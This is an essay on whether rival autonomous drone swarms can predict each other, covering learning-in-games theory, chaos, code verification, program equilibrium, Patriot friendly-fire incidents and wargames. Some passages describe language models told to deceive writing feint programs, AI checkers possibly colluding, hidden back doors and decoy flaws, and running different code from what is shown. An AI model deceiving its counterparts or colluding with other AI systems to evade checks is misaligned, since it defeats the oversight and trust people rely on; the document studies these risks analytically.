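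Foster and Young's result also depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. An engineer can give a drone a random number generator that sends it left half the time. The drone then randomises even when its two options aren't exactly equally good. This breaks Foster and Young's definition of rational play, but the drone loses very little by it when the options are nearly equal. A rival could learn the drone's odds by counting how often it goes left.

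### Assumptions that bring learning back

As Foster and Young recount, the economists Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that two players learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

The economist Nachbar replied that the condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to estimate the bias. In nearly every round the estimate makes one move look better, so the player chooses that move instead of randomizing. Each player is therefore wrong to be certain that the other is tossing a coin. The same problem arises with the two lists that could not both contain the truth.

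*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) weakens the requirements by dropping the assumption that players choose the exact best reply to everything they believe. Kang's agents instead pick one hypothesis about the rival at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is, and play the best reply to that.

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an agent that guesses in this way loses at most *D* = 1 − Σ*p*², where the *p*s are the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and gives 10 per cent to another loses at most 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. At 99 per cent the maximum loss falls to about 0.02. As evidence accumulates, guessing becomes almost as good as exact calculation, and Kang proves that play eventually comes close to an equilibrium.

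The proof works only if the rival's true strategy is on the agent's finite list and play reveals that strategy, or one that is equivalent for the agent's purposes. The strategies on the lists in Kang's experiments are deterministic, so an agent can rule one out as soon as the rival makes a move that strategy did not predict, much as in the majority vote. Copies of one small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played five repeated games against each other, and the results matched the theory. Rival militaries' weapons would not be copies of each other, and neither side would have an agreed list of what the other might do.

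Kang also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which being predictable leaves every player worse off. The test compares what each player can secure by mixing moves with what they can secure by committing to one move that the other side can foresee. In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, mixing secures 0.5 on average and committing secures 0. The theorem doesn't apply when committing is worse than mixing for every player. Attack and defence often have this structure, because if a drone always approaches from the left, the defender will soon learn to guard that side.

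In a crisis, unlike in a battle, each government can gain from being predictable if both want their swarms to keep apart. A theorem like Kang's could then apply to the patrols until the shooting starts, but it guarantees only that the two sides will eventually get close to an equilibrium, with no limit on how long that takes.

### Learning that never settles down

So far the obstacle has been a forecast that changes the behaviour it is about. Players who never forecast at all, and just repeat what has worked, can also be hard to predict. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two such players in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each gradually adjusts how often it uses each move according to

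rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (payoff of move *i* − average payoff),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of the time that it plays move *i*. Moves that do better than average become more common.

In the ordinary game, where ties score zero, the players' strategies loop around the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time and never reach it. The loops are regular, so an observer can extrapolate them. Sato and colleagues then let one player gain a little from every tie at the other's expense. Of the five starting points for which they report detailed figures, three led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25 and a win 1, and four did when a tie was worth 0.5.

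Chaos here means that paths from two almost identical starting positions separate exponentially. The fastest measured rate for the 0.25 game was 0.049 per unit of time, which doubles a small error about every 14 units (ln 2 / 0.049). An analyst who measured both strategies a thousand times more precisely could usefully forecast only about 140 units further ahead. Regular and chaotic paths also lie so close together that an analyst cannot tell from the starting position which kind will follow.

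If one player's learning follows a regular loop, a rival can extrapolate the loop and exploit it. Sato and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not proved, that sophisticated enough players will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because only then is there nothing left to exploit.

An observer can still learn a lot about a chaotic system. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) reconstructs the learning process of the same 0.25 game from a small amount of data. Paths from the reconstructed system produce cross-sections almost indistinguishable from the originals. An observer with such a reconstruction would know how the players learn, but could forecast their behavior only a short time ahead.

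#### Large games

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, and the tie rule is a special case. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) looks for typical behavior in randomly generated two-player games with 50 moves per player. Each player keeps a score *Q* for every move. After each round, the player multiplies the old score by (1 − α) and adds what the move would have earned on average against the rival's current strategy. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*).

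The parameter α sets how much players forget, from weighing every past round equally at α = 0 to counting only the latest one at α = 1. A higher β makes players favour high-scoring moves more strongly. A third parameter, Γ, describes how far the players' interests conflict. Their interests are strictly opposed at Γ = −1, and their payoffs are unrelated at Γ = 0.

Galla and Farmer found that both players settled on fixed strategies when their interests were close to strictly opposed and their memories were short. When payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, the strategies typically cycled or became chaotic. The chaos was most complicated when interests were moderately opposed (Γ around −0.6) and players forgot almost nothing, which Galla and Farmer could not explain.

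In the chaotic cases, a player might almost stop using a move for a long time, with its probability falling as low as 10⁻⁷², and then use it heavily in a burst. A weapon that learned this way could show no sign of a manoeuvre in years of radar tracks and then use it every day.

When strategies follow a cycle or simple chaos, an observer can predict what comes next by finding a past moment that resembles the present and assuming the same thing will follow. This stops working as the number of independent dimensions grows, because past moments rarely resemble the present closely enough. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at about five dimensions. Strategies in the 50-move games move through a space of 98 dimensions, although the chaos may occupy only part of it. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are "inherently unlearnable", meaning that any learning method would end in this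 sort of high-dimensional chaos.

#### Why strictly opposed players can be stable or chaotic

Sato and colleagues found chaos between strictly opposed players, whereas Galla and Farmer found such players the most stable. The results differ because Sato's players forget nothing; they weigh every past round equally, so α is zero. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) shows that in large random games between two strictly opposed players, any forgetting is enough for strategies to converge, because it steadily pulls each player back towards using all its moves.

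Sanders and colleagues calculate that when payoffs are unrelated, very large games settle only if α/β exceeds √(e(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten. Galla and Farmer cite experiments in which people's choices suggest a ratio of around 0.03, well inside the chaotic range. But the ratio varied a lot between experiments, all of which used small games.

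| Interests of two players | Forgetting | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly opposed | None | Regular loops or chaos, depending on the game and the starting point |
| Strictly opposed | Some | Fixed strategies |
| Partly opposed or unrelated | Slow | Cycles or chaos |
| Partly opposed or unrelated | Fast | Fixed strategies |
| Partly shared | Slow | One of several fixed strategies, depending on the starting point |

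A third participant makes the problem worse. With more than two players, Sanders and colleagues find chaos even among strictly opposed players who forget, if they forget slowly. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, without a special rule for ties, when three players are linked in a triangle. If a third navy flew its own learning swarm over the strait, what the north had learned from years of two-sided encounters might no longer apply.

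Foster and Young prove that strictly opposed players never learn to predict each other if they are perfectly rational. Galla and Farmer's players are not perfectly rational. They shift their odds smoothly as scores change, so they keep randomising even when their options' scores are not exactly tied, and they can settle on odds that a rival can learn. If rival weapons are imprecise in this way, they may be easier to predict than perfect optimisers.

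### What applies to weapons

Foster and Young's theorem concerns endless play, so it does not strictly apply to a three-week war. Two sides that would predict each other badly over endless play could still predict each other well enough if they met only 40 times. But the contradiction behind the theorem arises even in a single exchange. If one drone must match the other's choice and the other must avoid being matched, they cannot both act on correct predictions of a definite move.

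The chaos results depend on both sides continually learning from each other. If each military freezes its software before deployment, the process that Sato and colleagues describe never starts. The US requirement for a new review after some algorithm changes is a step toward such a freeze. Engineers would still adapt the software between deployments, but quarterly updates over ten years make only 40 steps. Sanders and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 500,000 steps before they classified a game as chaotic. Weapons that kept learning during a mission could take many more steps, so the results are a warning about those weapons.

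Majority voting suits frozen software best, so it is the most relevant of these results to weapons in the near future. But it needs informative encounters, which are scarce. An hour's patrol might produce thousands of position readings, nearly all showing ordinary flight. Suppose the swarms meet once a week and nobody fires in 300 meetings, which takes almost six years. If each meeting carried an independent 1 per cent risk of shooting, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no shooting in all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Meetings in a crisis would probably be riskier than the ones the north had been counting.

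A software update can make earlier observations of a weapon useless. Armed forces already update some equipment this way. The US Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets out procedures for reprogramming the systems that detect and jam enemy signals. Militaries do this when their own or the enemy's equipment or tactics change.

Suppose the south replaces its drone software every quarter, and each weekly patrol yields one informative reaction. The north gets 13 observations per version, fewer than the 16 or so it needed even when the candidates split evenly. Most updates probably change only part of a program, so some of what the north learned would carry over. But the south may also update its software because the north is succeeding. If northern drones start anticipating southern turns, southern engineers have a reason to change those turns,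 and Foster and Young's feedback then operates through people and procurement offices.

#### Behaviour held back for war

Militaries also deliberately hide how their equipment will behave. A radar might, for instance, keep certain frequencies unused until fighting begins. The US military calls such hidden capabilities wartime reserve modes. Its official definition covers characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. To qualify, they must help in war if opposing commanders don't know about them or misunderstand them before their first use, and an enemy who knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.

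In drone software, a reserve mode could be as simple as a different response ratio. Say the north has measured the southern ratio at 1.2 over several years. With the north's own ratio of 0.8, the product is 0.96 and disturbances die out. If the south's wartime setting is 1.5, the product becomes 1.2 and a disturbance grows sixfold in ten rounds. The north would still expect disturbances to die out, even though its measurement was accurate.

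Suppose years of watching have narrowed the southern peacetime software to a single program, but that program could switch to any of 1,000 wartime modes. If the north predicts by majority vote, it could still make up to nine errors, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining modes. All of those errors would come after the switch, when errors would do the most harm.

The north could try to provoke a reaction instead of waiting for one. US doctrine includes electromagnetic probing, which means sending signals into an adversary's devices to learn what they do. The north can use a probe to test situations that ordinary patrols never produce, but the south can leave its reserve mode switched off during the probe. A probe realistic enough to trigger the mode might also look like the start of an attack.

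Reserve modes matter most in a crisis and in the first hours of fighting, when neither government has seen how the other's weapons behave in war. Watching them beforehand can't reveal a part of the program that never runs in peacetime, though someone who had the code could at least see that it was there. Reserve modes are less of an obstacle in a long war, because each side sees the other's wartime behaviour daily and can learn it, at least until the next update.

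## Would reading the other side's code make the outcome predictable?

Suppose a spy gives the northern engineers a full copy of the southern drone software. They can now find a wartime mode that never runs on patrol, and test the software in situations that no patrol has yet encountered. But they may still be unable to predict what the two swarms will do when they meet, either because the software is too complicated to analyse or because its designers made it choose at random.

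### What no checking program can do

The northern engineers might want to know whether the southern software could ever fire first. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a tool that could read any program and answer that question correctly. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, as long as some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

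The theorem builds on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, an engineer could use it to write a contrary program. This program takes in a program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text. It then runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops if the prediction is no. When the engineer gives the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker is wrong.

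A drone could be programmed to run an arbitrary calculation and fire only when it finishes. A tool that could always tell whether such a drone will ever fire could also tell whether any given calculation finishes, and no tool can do that for every calculation.

Even if a program is guaranteed to finish quickly, reading its code may not reveal everything it could do. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) considers programs that finish in a time at most proportional to the length of their input. It proves that no algorithm can always tell whether some input would make such a program carry out a particular instruction. In the proof, a program that receives *n* readings runs the first *n* steps of a hidden calculation, and fires if the calculation finishes within them. In the paper's example, a supposedly reformed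 villain hands over the source code for a railway switch, and a robot must decide whether the switch could ever send a train into a group of workers. No robot can decide every case of this kind correctly, even with the complete code.

However, the proof relies on inputs of unlimited length. A drone that takes ten readings a second and lands after ten hours receives at most 360,000 readings, each with a limited number of possible values. The number of possible missions is therefore finite, and a checker with enough time could try them all. In practice, there are too many to try. If the software bases a decision on just 20 readings with 100 possible values each, it can face 10⁴⁰ different situations. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years.

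Englert and colleagues also acknowledge that the cases that defeat a checker might be rare and artificial. Engineers can choose to write software that others can check, and Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. The south could, for instance, hand-write ten lines of code that block firing unless a warning flag is set. A northern engineer could verify those lines in an afternoon. But if a trained network sets the flag, the engineer still has to work out when the network will do so.

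### Why a network's weights reveal so little

A neural network consists of many simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is active and passes the total on. Otherwise it passes on zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives mostly correct answers on a set of examples. No single weight stands for a rule such as "attack anything closer than 110 metres". The network's answer depends on which units are active, and 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these never occur, but a reader can't tell which by looking at the weights.

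The former US defence secretary Ash Carter wrote in 2022 that the enormous number of tiny calculations in such algorithms makes literal transparency "completely impractical". Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, quotes this in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. Scharre describes an experiment with networks that usually recognised objects about as well as people do. The networks were more than 99.6 per cent confident that images resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects, and people could not guess which images would cause these errors.

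Hand-written code is much easier to interpret. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a simple repeated game and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that used random numbers. Anyone with the code could have predicted the other strategies perfectly by running them for ten rounds, but reading is more useful when there are too many situations to test by running the code.

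#### How far formal verification has got

Formal verification tools try to prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a given range. The simplest method calculates a lower and upper bound on each unit's output, but these bounds are often too loose. For example, suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a method that doesn't track that the copies are equal can only bound the output between −1 and 1.

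The tool can tighten the bounds by splitting the range. Halving it ten times narrows the bounds to about ±0.001 but creates 1,024 pieces to check. With five inputs, each split this finely, a network would need 1,024⁵ pieces, or about 10¹⁵. The best tools avoid this mistake by tracking how units depend on one another, but they still have to split many harder problems into pieces.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. The organisers of the 2025 round ran all entries on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in their report on the 2026 round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that neural network verification "remains an open problem". Eleven teams entered, and the organisers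 set 3,618 problems. One group of problems concerned aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

Most of these problems are about how one network responds to one set of inputs. In the strait, each response changes the other side's next input, and the engineers would have to follow that loop over many steps. One set of competition problems concerned the stability of a control loop, but its network had only 275 parameters and six inputs. The tools are improving, though. In 2026, a Stony Brook University team took second place with a tool it had built in two months, mainly by having an AI model write the code.

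Verification also leaves two gaps that better tools alone won't close. First, someone has to write down the property to prove, and for "never fires first" that means defining a first shot in terms of sensor readings. Second, computers round numbers slightly differently, so a network whose output is right at the firing threshold may fire on one machine and hold fire on another. Ladner and colleagues had to rewrite the competition's rules in 2026 because of discrepancies like this.

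Without a proof, northern engineers who have both programs must rely on simulated encounters, which can show roughly how often shooting starts but can't rule it out.

### Why militaries hide code anyway

A rival who can predict a weapon can also trick it, by learning its rules and putting it in situations where they fail. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, also known as behavioural exploitation, and distinguishes it from breaking into a system or sending it false data.

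If the south reads in the code that northern drones treat any approach of more than 110 metres as an attack, southern drones can repeatedly approach by 109 metres without drawing fire. The south can also send a cheap decoy 111 metres forward to make the northern swarm waste ammunition. Neither trick requires the south to hack a northern computer. Because every drone of the same type runs the same software, a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them.

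Disclosure may also help an attacker more than a cautious neighbour. Verification tools look for counterexamples as well as proofs, and a counterexample to "this network always recognises a friendly drone" shows an attacker how to make the swarm attack its own drones. The attacker needs only one such failure, whereas a neighbour who wants reassurance needs to know that there are none. With a copy of the weights, the attacker can search for as long as it likes without the owner noticing.

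Militaries therefore have reasons to keep code secret even if publishing it would make an accidental clash less likely. A UK Ministry of Defence policy document that Trusilo quotes called absolute transparency about how each AI system works "neither desirable nor practicable".

### Publishing the odds

In some situations, a side can publish its rules without giving the rival anything to exploit. But suppose the two sides play matching pennies again, this time with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. If the north publishes a deterministic rule, however complicated, the south can run it, see the next move in advance and win every round.

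Suppose instead that the north publishes a rule to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and keeps each choice hidden until both sides have moved. If the player who wants a match plays heads with probability *p* and the other plays heads with probability *q*, the first player's average score is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). When *p* is one half, this is zero whatever *q* is, so the south gains nothing from knowing the rule. Zero is also the highest average score that either player can guarantee, and game theorists call it the value of the game.

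| What the north publishes | What the south can predict | North's average score per round against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic rule | Every move | −1 |
| Heads 60 per cent of the time, draws kept private | The odds | −0.2 |
| Heads 50 per cent of the time, draws kept private | The odds | 0 |
| Heads 50 per cent of the time, draws known in advance | Every move | −1 |

The last row matters because computers often calculate "random" numbers from a starting value. The north can publish the program that does this, but it must keep the starting value secret. Cryptographers follow a similar principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

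John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a safe set of odds exists in every two-player game with finitely many moves and strictly opposed interests. A side that publishes those odds can still guarantee itself as much as it could in secret, though it might have won more by outguessing a weak opponent. The published odds may also reveal what that side values. Suppose the north can guard only one of two sites, and the eastern one is worth twice as much to it. The north does best to guard the eastern site two-thirds of the time. If the south didn't already know which site the north valued more, it could learn this from the published odds.

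The south would learn only frequencies from such a rule. If northern drones choose left or right with equal probability, the south can predict with about 96 per cent confidence that between 40 and 60 of the next 100 approaches will come from the left. It would still be uncertain about any single approach, even with the code public, because the north randomises the choice deliberately.

The campaign web page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* describes such weapons in general as unpredictable by design, so that they stay ahead of enemy systems, but it gives no example of one. Matching pennies does show why a designer might want an unpredictable weapon, although a drone that manoeuvres randomly could still follow a fixed rule about when to fire.

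Trusilo argues that a swarm may be more reliable as a whole even though its individual drones are less predictable, partly because the enemy finds it harder to defend against. Suppose each of 30 drones independently has an even chance of getting past a defence. Nobody can predict which ones will succeed, but at least eight will get through 99.7 per cent of the time. If the drones share a flaw or copy each other's mistakes, their chances are not independent, and the number that will get through is much less predictable.

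A commander who needs eight drones to arrive can plan around that figure. But one shot could start an accidental war. If each of the 30 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly opening fire during an encounter, the chance that at least one does is about 3 per cent. A swarm can therefore be reliable enough for its mission and still be dangerous in a crisis.

### When openness could help both sides

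Two governments that want to avoid a clash have a reason to be predictable. Suppose each can order its swarm to hold back or close in, and they score the results as follows, with the north's score first.

| | South holds back | South closes in |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| North closes in | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores more by closing in, whatever the other does, so both close in and score 1, although both would score 3 if they held back.

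Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Both sides could submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, close in.*

If both sides submit this program, the texts match and each side scores 3. If the north submits anything else, the texts differ, so the southern program closes in and the north scores at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The equilibrium holds even if the two sides meet only once. A published program that always held back would fail, because the south could read it, close in and score 5.

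Other researchers used the same trick as early as 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs that read each other can sustain any combination of strategies in which every player gets at least the score that the others could hold it down to. In the strait, this includes mutual restraint, but also two programs that always close in. In matching pennies, each side can only average a score of zero, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Reading each other's code therefore helps only when both sides can gain from it, and even then it doesn't guarantee that they will.

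#### Programs that need not be identical

An extra space in one copy of Tennenholtz's program would stop the two copies from cooperating, and rival militaries are unlikely to run identical software. LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) showed that programs that aren't even nearly identical can also cooperate, by reasoning about each other's code.

One program of this kind, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove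 "if statement S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The two copies fit this pattern because finding a proof that both will cooperate would make both cooperate.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks results like this with the proof checker Lean, although some still depend on an open question about the length of proofs. Applying this approach to weapons is difficult because DupocBot has to prove how its opponent will act. This might be feasible for a page of hand-written code, but the verification competition shows how hard it would be for a large trained network.

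Simulation is an alternative to proof. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its choice. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, and each level then copies the cooperation of the one below it. This simple version fails with three participants. If each program simulates the two others with 95 per cent probability, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth level has more than 600.

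#### Experiments with partial and hostile openness

Rivals might show each other only part of their software. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a belief about its opponent instead of the full code. More accurate information allowed more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a simulated population where successful programs multiplied. (They regard this as a danger in their own field, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude.)

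Openness didn't always favour cooperation when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of a language model write the programs. Each copy could study its opponent's last program before rewriting its own. Only copies told to deceive when it was to their advantage often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead a reader, and deception gained them little extra. In a simulated population playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperators could form a stable group, but so could deceivers. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take each other's, purely self-interested programs displaced both groups.

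#### Is the code on display the code that runs?

The program equilibrium results depend above all on each side running the program it shows. Tennenholtz's players hand their programs to a shared computer, which runs both, so neither player can substitute a different program. The strait has no such computer. If the north shows the matching program but secretly runs one that closes in, it scores 5 and the south scores 0.

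The south therefore has to judge how likely it is that the north is being honest. Let *r* be that probability. The south scores 3*r* on average if it runs the matching program, and 1 if it closes in, whether or not the north is honest. The matching program is therefore the better choice when *r* is above one-third. But being deceived in a military crisis could be far worse than scoring 0. If the south scores −20 when deceived, the matching program is better only when 3*r* − 20(1 − *r*) > 1, so the south would need to be more than 91 per cent sure that the north is honest.

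The program must also make the final decision. If a southern officer can override the software, the north has to predict the officer's decisions too. And a program written to hold back may still close in if its sensors report the situation incorrectly.

A 2016 contest shows what can happen when rivals can inspect some of each other's software. On 4 August, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pitted seven automated hacking systems against each other in Las Vegas, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system had to patch a set of flawed programs while attacking its rivals' versions of them. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) reports that competitors could download each other's patched programs and network filters, and had a round to study each patch before it went into service. It describes no similar access to the hacking systems themselves,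 so the openness was only partial.

Some teams wrote their patches expecting rivals to read them. One planted an obvious flaw in most of its patched programs. The flaw worked on the machines commonly used to analyse software, but the contest hardware handled one instruction differently, so the program never reached the flaw there. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied the patches, but no rival did. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team had successfully exploited a flaw a rival had introduced by accident.

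The team with the decoy had met Tennenholtz's condition, because its rivals downloaded the same file that it ran. The rivals were misled because they studied the file on different machines. Northern engineers with a genuine copy of the southern code could make the same mistake unless they could also run it on a southern drone's computer.

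## What do military incidents, wargames and simulated crises show?

Past encounters might help predict what two swarms will do if neither radar tracks nor a stolen copy of the code can settle it. The best evidence would come from opposing weapons that chose their own targets and reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. Much of the evidence comes from less direct cases. Automated air defences have fired on the wrong aircraft in a real war, but those aircraft belonged to their own side rather than an opponent. Wargames involve rival players, but people choose the moves. Language models have played both sides of a simulated crisis with no people involved, but they played national leaders rather than drones.

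### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a ground radar with interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that the crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, with eight successes and a probable ninth. But Patriots also fired on two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

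One was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The crew electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired, as their self-defence rules allowed. They had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament, lists several contributory factors, including a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. The other aircraft was a US F/A-18 fighter, which the Patriot system misidentified as a ballistic missile.

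Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were therefore against friendly aircraft. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so the Patriots fired on only one in 20,500. Such a rare mistake still made up a large share of engagements because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. The problem is extreme for a peacetime patrol over the strait, because almost nothing it detects is an attack and so almost any shot it fires will be a mistake.

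The Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so the incident doesn't strictly involve an autonomous weapon. However, the Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It judged that this design suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions over Iraq, and recommended giving operators more control. An operator who has less than a minute to decide and has learned to trust the display may provide little independent check on the system.

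The allies' aircraft and air defences also shared an identification system, a protection that two rival swarms would lack. The system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

#### The fighter that bombed a radar

A third incident in 2003 looks more like the encounter in the strait. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. Each side wrongly read the other as hostile, and the two systems were coupled because the radar's tracking prompted the fighter's attack.

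But a pilot decided to bomb in response to the radar signal, and both sides belonged to the same coalition, which could stop the shooting once it understood what had happened. Enemies would have much more reason to shoot back. Even though all the systems belonged to the coalition, the board often lacked enough data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in the three incidents.

#### Is there a case between enemies?

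None of these incidents was an unforeseen spiral between opposing machines, and Leys knew of no case of one. The radar incident consisted of one action and one reaction, and in the other two the aircraft never attacked the Patriots.

Ukraine is the obvious place to look for a spiral between rival autonomous weapons, because both sides fly huge numbers of drones and many of those drones can steer themselves on the final approach. In a spiral, each machine's response sets off the other's next response before an operator intervenes. Self-steering alone doesn't produce this. If an interceptor homes in on a reconnaissance drone that is flying a fixed route, the interceptor reacts to its target but the target doesn't react back.

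An investigator would need logs from both aircraft to prove that two drones had provoked each other into attacking, and armies at war have little reason to share their logs. From the ground, the clash might look just like one that the drones' operators had ordered. The lack of a public case would therefore be weak evidence that this had never happened.

### RAND's war over the Senkaku Islands

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the US research organisation RAND, describes a wargame with enemies on opposite sides. It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, says the team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody noticed or cared.

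The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives a different move-by-move account of the wargame. The United States and Japan held naval exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. A Chinese AI system then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The US side saw no point in the blockade, and it failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

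When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

Wong says the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage, and RAND also lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation. The move-by-move account supports the point about surprise better than the one about speed. The small, strange blockade came from a machine, and the US side couldn't tell what it meant, but it isn't clear that any step happened too fast for people to follow. Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft seem to have felt low-stakes to the side making them, and the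 allies themselves chose to sink the submarine.

RAND also compared how the two sides had organised themselves. The United States and Japan mostly let people make the decisions and sent machines to the front. In China's forces, machines made the decisions and people crewed the ships and submarines. RAND considers the American and Japanese arrangement less likely to cause escalation, but China controlled the pace of escalation and came out ahead. A government that copied the safer arrangement might therefore worry about losing the initiative.

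The study describes only one game, and RAND calls it exploratory. Other players might have dismissed the lone destroyer or sunk it on sight. A more basic limit of tabletop games is that people have to supply the machines' behaviour. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and engagement statistics. Such a game can show how people respond to machines that behave oddly, but it can't reveal two programs interacting in a way that nobody wrote into the rules.

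The Washington think tank Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution later ran a tabletop game specifically about encounters between US and Chinese uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the participants wanted the United States and its allies to adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to. Their advice is informed, but it doesn't show how often such encounters would go wrong.

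### What CSIS found when it hid the rival's AI

RAND's game has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same players would have escalated without autonomous systems. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias similarly complain that claims about AI and escalation had rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, without being tested. They ran a randomised experiment instead.

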